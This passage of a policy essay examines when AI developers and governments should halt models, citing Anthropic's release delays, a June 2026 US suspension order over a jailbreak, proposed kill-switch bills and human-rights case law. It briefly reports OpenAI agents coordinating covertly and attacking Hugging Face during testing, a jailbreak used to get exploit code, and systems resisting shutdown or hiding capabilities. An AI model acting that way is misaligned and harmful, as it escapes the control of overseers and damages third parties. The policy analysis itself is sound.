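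Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is short, but it affects a high priority for the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Tech Trenches doubts that the rule will hold, because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment, so the company could end it without breaking a promise.

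### What the stops cost

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what a late release might cost. EconoTimes puts it at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports growth of 145 percent in the second quarter and 45 percent in the third. Together, these figures imply third-quarter revenue of about $16.8 billion. More than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

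Customers who can't have a new model usually keep paying for an old one, so Anthropic would lose only the difference. If a launch came six weeks late and revenue was 10 percent lower during that time, the loss would be

$16.8 billion × 6/13 × 10% ≈ $780 million

since a quarter has 13 weeks. That is less than the company's $1 billion loss in the running example, and some of it would be money that Anthropic would have spent on computing. At 2 percent the loss is about $160 million, and at 30 percent it is about $2.3 billion. The 10 percent is a guess, and the company has published nothing that would replace it. Its loss could also be larger if customers switched to a rival and stayed there.

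Investors did not seem to regard the November delay as a heavy loss. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that a major group of stock indexes added the company that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the announcement. The blog also finds that Anthropic's warnings this year have tended to coincide with product launches or fundraising, but concedes it can't prove anyone planned this.

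Most of the six stops were also delays, so the companies could expect to earn much of the money later, whereas the company in the running example has to give up its whole profit. A developer's willingness to wait six weeks is therefore weak evidence that it would give up a finished model for good. The list is also biased, because companies announce when they stop but seldom when they considered stopping and decided it was too expensive.

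Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that a delay happened as described. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, but accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The outside evaluators Anthropic has let in could check the dates. Infobae reports that they may publish their findings without the company's editorial control, and that Anthropic may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Mowshowitz says that the evaluators have not received the full access Anthropic promised. The company could resolve this doubt with little effort by giving them its training schedule in advance and letting them report any change.

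## When governments must order a stop

A government that orders a stop forces other people to bear a loss, so it needs a stronger justification than a company that chooses to do so itself by stopping its own system. A government can also have the power to order a stop without having a duty to use it. A fire inspector who can close a crowded nightclub may often let the owner off with a warning, but must close it if the fire exits are chained shut.

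### Whether a government can do more than its duty

A company that stops a system for the public's benefit may be doing more than it has to. One argument implies that a government can hardly ever do the same:

1. Governments act by coercion, because they make people obey orders and pay taxes.
2. Coercion is permissible only when justice requires it.
3. So a government that goes beyond what justice requires acts wrongly.

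Governments put on celebrations, give grants to poets and preserve old buildings. Most people think these acts are good but optional. If the argument is right, such acts are wrong, because the government pays for them with money it took from people who may not value them. Stop orders could not be optional either. The government would be allowed to make the company in the running example and its users give up $3 billion only if justice required it.

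The second premise seems too strict, but anyone who rejects it has to say what else can justify coercion. If a majority's taste for poetry can justify it, perhaps a majority's dislike of a company can justify closing the company. But the argument counts more against arts grants than against a government order to stop, because preventing people from endangering others is the least controversial use of coercion. Even people who would abolish arts grants usually accept laws against drunk driving.

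Governments can also justly choose, within limits, how strictly to prevent danger. A country may set its motorway speed limit at 110 or 130 kilometres an hour without wronging anyone, although the lower limit saves some lives and the higher one saves time. Legislatures have a similar choice over AI thresholds. In the running example, a disproportion factor of 1 gives a threshold of 30 in 100,000 and a factor of 10 gives 3 in 100,000, and a legislature could reasonably choose any figure in that range. The actual chance falls within the range, so a stop is optional until the legislature chooses. After that, officials would treat developers unfairly if they enforced the threshold against one and excused another.

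A government has much less freedom to favour itself than a private person, who may protect their own career even if that leaves strangers somewhat worse off. A minister must not leave a dangerous model running because its developer pays a lot of tax, or because a shutdown would embarrass the party.

A government can also ask a company to stop. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest in June 2026 at the request of the US government, which relied on voluntary agreements. A request avoids the objection to coercion only if the company can safely refuse, which is doubtful when the same government has just forced a rival's models off the market.

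### A real and immediate risk

The best-known legal test of when a government *must* use its powers to protect life comes from the European Court of Human Rights. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a family complained that the police had ignored warnings about a teacher who was obsessed with a pupil. The teacher eventually shot the boy and killed his father. The court held that a government violates the right to life if three things are true:

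1. The authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual" from another person's crimes.
2. They had the power to do something about it.
3. They failed to take steps that one could reasonably expect and that might have avoided the risk.

The court added that the duty must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities. It found that the British police had not violated the right to life, because they did not have good enough reason at any decisive stage to think that the family's lives were in danger.

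A risk can be real even if it is unlikely to happen. In *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012), a British hospital let a suicidal patient go home for a weekend, and she killed herself. Experts had estimated the risk at about 5 percent on the first day, rising to 20 percent by the third. The UK Supreme Court decided that this was a real risk, and that "immediate" meant present and continuing.

The danger in the running example doesn't meet the *Osman* test. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is 500 times smaller than 5 percent, each person's risk is only 1 in 80 million, and nobody could identify the victims in advance. The number of possible deaths doesn't change this result, because the test concerns danger to particular people and has no step that multiplies a small chance by a large number of deaths. The test could require a government to act if officials learned that a group was using a model to prepare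 an attack on a certain city, but it would not require action on a general forecast that AI might one day kill everyone.

American constitutional law doesn't even go this far. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers knew that a father was probably beating his small son but left the boy with him, and the father later beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution gave the boy no right to the state's protection from his father. So even if the US government had a moral duty and full legal power to stop a dangerous model, people might be unable to sue it for doing nothing.

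### Dangerous activities

The European court extended the duty in *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004). A rubbish tip in Istanbul stood above a slum, and in May 1991 experts warned the authorities that methane in it might explode. Nobody installed a system to extract the gas. Almost two years later the tip exploded and killed 39 people. The court held that a government must protect life in any dangerous activity, public or private, by licensing and supervising it and setting safety rules. It found that Turkey had violated the right to life, partly because extracting the gas would have been effective without costing the state too much.

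This case is closer to AI than *Osman* is, because the danger came from an activity rather than a criminal and threatened whoever lived near the tip. The explosion came two years after the warning, so a risk can be "immediate" without being about to happen. If a government's own testers reported that a model could escape its developer's control, their report would resemble the methane warning.

But the experts in Istanbul had found a known gas in a particular place, and engineers understood how it explodes. Nobody has comparable evidence for most AI catastrophes. The remedy in Turkey was also cheap, while withholding the model in the running example costs three times the expected harm. So *Öneryıldız* supports a duty to regulate AI more clearly than a duty to stop it. That duty may require a government to acquire the power to inspect and halt dangerous activities even if no system is yet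 dangerous enough to halt.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, try to close the gap between a known danger and a speculative one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experts disagree about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but generally agree that it isn't zero.
2. Under the *precautionary principle*, governments may not postpone preventive measures merely because science is uncertain, if waiting could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
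3. This is a general principle of international law, and it covers threats to humanity's existence as well as to the environment.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from such threats.
5. So international law already obliges states to regulate AI in order to reduce the risk of extinction.

This argument does cover speculative catastrophes, but its first step requires too little evidence. Almost anything has a non-zero chance of causing a disaster. Druzin and colleagues also cite a survey in which over a third of researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, but someone can believe that and still think such a catastrophe very unlikely. The argument would be stronger if it required, as HSE does, good reason to believe that serious harm might occur.

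The third step is the most legally contested. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. Its most famous statement, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, concerns the environment and calls for "cost-effective" measures, so it doesn't support precaution regardless of cost. A government could also cite the right to life as a reason against a halt if the halt delayed medicines that would save many people.

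If the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate. Governments could fulfil that duty by requiring tests, reports and emergency plans, and might never have to order a stop. Druzin and colleagues complain that existing rules, including the European Union's AI Act, don't directly address extinction. This has been less true since the EU's 2025 code of practice, which lists loss of control among the serious risks that developers must assess.

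Human-rights duties are also a poor way to reach the companies that matter most. The United States never joined the European Convention, so the two European judgments don't bind it. France could keep an American model off the French market, but it can't stop a training run in Texas, and a government has no duty to do what it can't. The European court also tends to rule only after someone has died.

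### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, the version for the public, and Mythos 5, the version for selected organisations. The letter cited national security, and the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

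The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had told the company, only verbally, of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company's main objections were that the jailbreak was narrow, that it had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws which other public models could also find, and that nobody had shown it had led to any harm. The company also argued that if governments recalled models on such evidence, the whole industry would have to halt new releases, since no developer can make a model that nobody can jailbreak.

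The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that older and weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

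The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and users everywhere got Fable 5 back on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the Commerce Department acted after the company agreed to security commitments. Anthropic has promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, tell them about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research.

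Critics attacked both the decision and the way the government made it. The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on an Anthropic advisory board, wrote in The Free Press that the order could cripple AI progress in the United States and elsewhere. That looks exaggerated as a forecast about this one order, because the models returned within three weeks and Anthropic has released several more since. He could still be right that companies will invest less if any model might become unavailable overnight.

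Krikorian made the more serious criticism, which doesn't depend on whether the model was safe. The government had published neither a technical finding nor a threshold that the model had crossed. It offered no independent review or way to contest the order, and it told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while the order took effect. Krikorian added that David Sacks, who defended the order, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, while Anthropic described a trivial flaw that other models share, and outsiders had no way to tell who was right.

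If Anthropic did refuse to fix a dangerous fault, some order was reasonable. But the government could have given the company a few days to fix the fault and threatened a suspension if it didn't. The official who drafted the order could also have asked how the company would comply, and would have learned that barring foreigners meant barring everybody. If weaker models could do the same things, the suspension removed very little danger. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, though the company says government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Based on what is publicly known, the order was probably not obligatory, and the government has not shown that it was justified.

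If the model's benefits and dangers in the running example are spread evenly over two years, a 19-day suspension would cost $78 million and prevent about 2.6 expected deaths, valued at $26 million. The suspension would be worthwhile if it also led to a repair that removed more than about 5 percent of the remaining danger. But the repair counts as a benefit of the suspension only if the company would not have made it with the model still running. Anthropic's new filter didn't obviously require the models to be offline.

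### What evidence and review an order needs

A short order doesn't necessarily need less evidence than a permanent one, because it may prevent fewer deaths as well as cost less. In the running example, a 45-day order costs $185 million instead of $3 billion. But if the danger is spread evenly over time, the order prevents only about six expected deaths, worth $62 million, which is no better value than stopping permanently.

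A short order is much better value when much of the danger comes early. Suppose somebody has just published a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and half of the total danger falls in the 45 days before the company can repair them. The order then prevents 50 expected deaths, a benefit valued at $500 million, at a cost of $185 million. So a government might be obliged to order a brief stop even where a permanent one would waste $2 billion. It needs evidence that the danger is both real and urgent, and must lift the order once the company has repaired the safeguards.

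The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would work roughly this way. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, which would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and what the developer must do to end it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

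The law can require developers to show that their systems are safe before release and still put the burden of proof on the Secretary after a sudden order. Before release, the developer has all the information and can wait. Once the government has issued a sudden order, only the government can explain why it acted. If the developer refused to hand over its test results, a judge could reasonably count that against it.

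Some evidence must stay secret, because publishing a jailbreak helps people use it. A judge can still review such evidence in private with the help of independent experts, and the government can publish its reason in general terms. In June, for example, officials could have said that researchers had used Fable 5 to find software flaws, without revealing the method.

A harder choice is whether a judge should approve a stop order before it takes effect. If the danger is spread evenly over two years, waiting a week for a judge exposes people to about 1 percent of it, but if an attack is already under way, all the damage could happen in that week. It is sensible to require a judge's approval in ordinary cases and let officials act alone in emergencies, under an order that lapses within days unless a judge confirms it. Giving the power to one body also helps, since each additional body that can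 order a stop on its own raises the chance of a mistaken one.

### Who pays for an ordered stop

A mistaken order can do a lot of damage. In the running example, 45 days without the model costs the company $62 million and its users $123 million. The AI Kill Switch Act does not provide compensation for either, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention any.

American courts seldom make the government pay for preventing harm. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the state of Virginia ordered a landowner to cut down his cedar trees because they carried a disease that ruined apple orchards nearby. He had done nothing wrong, but the Supreme Court held that the state didn't owe him the value of the trees. A developer whose model really is dangerous has a weaker claim to compensation than he did, because it created the danger.

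When governments order the slaughter of infected livestock, they often pay the farmers, partly because farmers who expect to lose everything have a reason to hide the disease. Developers also know about faults in their models before anyone else does, so a promise of partial compensation could encourage them to report those faults early.

A developer's claim to help with the cost of an ordered stop depends on how it behaved, just as it does when the developer chooses to stop. If it reported its test results honestly and the government acted on a reasonable suspicion that proved false, the public should pay at least part of the loss. If it hid bad results, it should get nothing. Users such as hospitals have a better claim than even an honest developer, because they had no control over the danger.

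Compensation would also affect officials' incentives. An agency that pays nothing for mistaken stops has too little reason to check its evidence, but one that must pay for them, and never for accidents it failed to prevent, may become too timid to order stops. Congress could avoid both problems by paying compensation from a separate fund and publishing the cost of each order.

### Powers in force and powers proposed

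Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission "may" make the request, so it is not obliged to. For high-risk AI systems, the Act will also require a way to halt them safely, such as a stop button.

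The United States has no equivalent. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to show the government their models before release, but disclaimed any power to license them. The Commerce Department therefore used an export law ten days later. Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, called this awkward, according to the Hungarian news site Mandiner. At the state level, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's S.B. 1047 in 2024, and Perez finds that state laws since then require reports and disclosures but don't let anyone halt a system.

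Members of Congress have proposed several powers, and none had become law by the end of November 2026.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a serious incident | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |
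| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department, after review by the National Security Agency | Before release | In House committees |
| Senate draft | US government | When it judges a model unsafe | Talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or damage | Not introduced |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary "may" order a stop once an incident has occurred. The incident could be an accident that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, or a system interfering with its own shutdown or hiding what it can do from the people monitoring it. A forecast of danger would not be enough, so the Secretary couldn't stop the model in the running example before the accident unless it first misbehaved in one of these ways.

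The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The developer could then go to a federal appeals court. The fine for defying the order would be up to $20 million a day, far more than the $1.4 million a day the company in the running example would earn from its model. But Anthropic's revenue averaged about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a large company that depended on one model might prefer to pay the fine.

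The bill may not cover the incident that prompted it, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, using a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to other people. Lieu wants the bill passed before 3 January, when this Congress ends and unpassed bills lapse.

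The FRONTIER Act is better suited to a danger that has not yet caused any known harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable, material" risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The definition sets a minimum severity but no minimum probability, so a court would have to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 risk is material. The Act also treats a model's safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model in the running example could pass this test, depending on how officials value lives.

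The Act would be the only law federal officials could use to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophe. They could no longer use an export law for that purpose, though they might still use one by giving a different reason. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without her Republican partner. The new version would override only weaker state laws. Democrats will control both houses from January, but their leaders haven't decided how to handle AI.

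Under the American AI Security Act, the government would instead act before a model's release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine a powerful model and would generally have to follow its recommendations. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. Official delay would therefore favour the company, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act it would keep the stop in place. A deadline before release makes sense if the agency has enough staff to meet it. Otherwise, the review could lapse for the models that are hardest to understand.

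Senate majority leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz drafted a bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The duty of care could matter as much as the power to block, because it would require companies to consider stopping before anyone ordered them to. But on 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled, and a month later lawmakers still hadn't moved the proposal forward.

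Lawmakers can support a kill switch and still oppose a wider halt. In October, Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican, both supported making sure developers can shut down dangerous systems but rejected slowing AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Guthrie's reason was that China would not stop.

### Court orders and kill switches

In a letter sent to Governor Newsom on 15 October, Anthropic proposed that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a "serious risk", according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The company opposed requiring developers to build kill switches for entire models. It argued that narrower measures, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer, would work better.

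After what happened in June, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. But a court order only settles who decides on a stop, and the developer still needs a kill switch to carry it out. Anthropic's objection is also surprising because it withdrew two models from all its customers on the evening it received the government's letter. It might reply that cutting off customers is much easier than stopping a system that has escaped its control. That is true, but people would need a kill switch most when a system has escaped.

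Narrow measures are better when one agent or customer is the problem, because they don't affect other users. They would have helped much less in July, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Disabling a single agent would have left hundreds running. A law could require developers to be able to take both narrow and broad measures, and require officials to use the narrower one whenever it is enough.

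Anthropic's draft federal bill sets stricter conditions for suspending a model than its letter does. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a judge in Washington could suspend a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal body could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

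The main weakness of Anthropic's draft is that, unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would never let the Commerce Department act before a judge approves, even for a few days. The two set nearly the same severity threshold. Anthropic has an interest in making orders against it harder to obtain, but its draft would still give the US government a clearer power than it has now. Allowing a short emergency order that expires unless a judge approves it would keep most of the protection Anthropic wants.

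### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. Two language models from different companies independently classified about 1,400 recorded incidents, using rules he had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, about 80 percent involved no stop at all.

He then looked at incidents where a stop was possible but nobody made one, and asked what was missing. When the harm was to information, money or society, the missing element was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system. When the harm was physical or the system was an agent, the missing element was mostly the technology. A law giving officials the power to order stops would therefore help with the first group but do little for the second unless somebody also built the means to carry out the orders.

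The 80 percent figure doesn't show that people should have stopped 970 systems. Some harms, such as a single fake video, are over before anyone could intervene, and in other cases a shutdown might have done more harm than the system did. The sample is also biased, because it includes only incidents in which an AI system did harm and so leaves out any stop that prevented all the harm. Using two models guards against one model's random mistakes, but both may make the same mistakes, since companies train language models on much of the same text. News reports also often leave out how an incident ended, so a model could record "no stop" when there was one.

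Perez also examined 40 laws, policies and standards on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None of the 40 fully explained how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, and when the system may restart. The count gives a minor guideline the same weight as a major statute, so it could understate the importance of the seven. In the June case, the US government and Anthropic had to work out the conditions for ending the suspension during the suspension itself, which supports the point about restarting.

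Legal authority to order a stop may not be enough either. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and became trapped by his clothing. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Officials with the power to stop AI systems could hesitate in the same way, especially if they expect to be blamed for an expensive mistake and each assumes somebody else knows more.

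A law that required officials to order a stop after every warning would cause too many mistaken stops, but a law could require them to decide whether to order one. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but the Secretary is not required to act. Congress could require the Secretary to either order a stop within a few days or send Congress a written explanation for not doing so.
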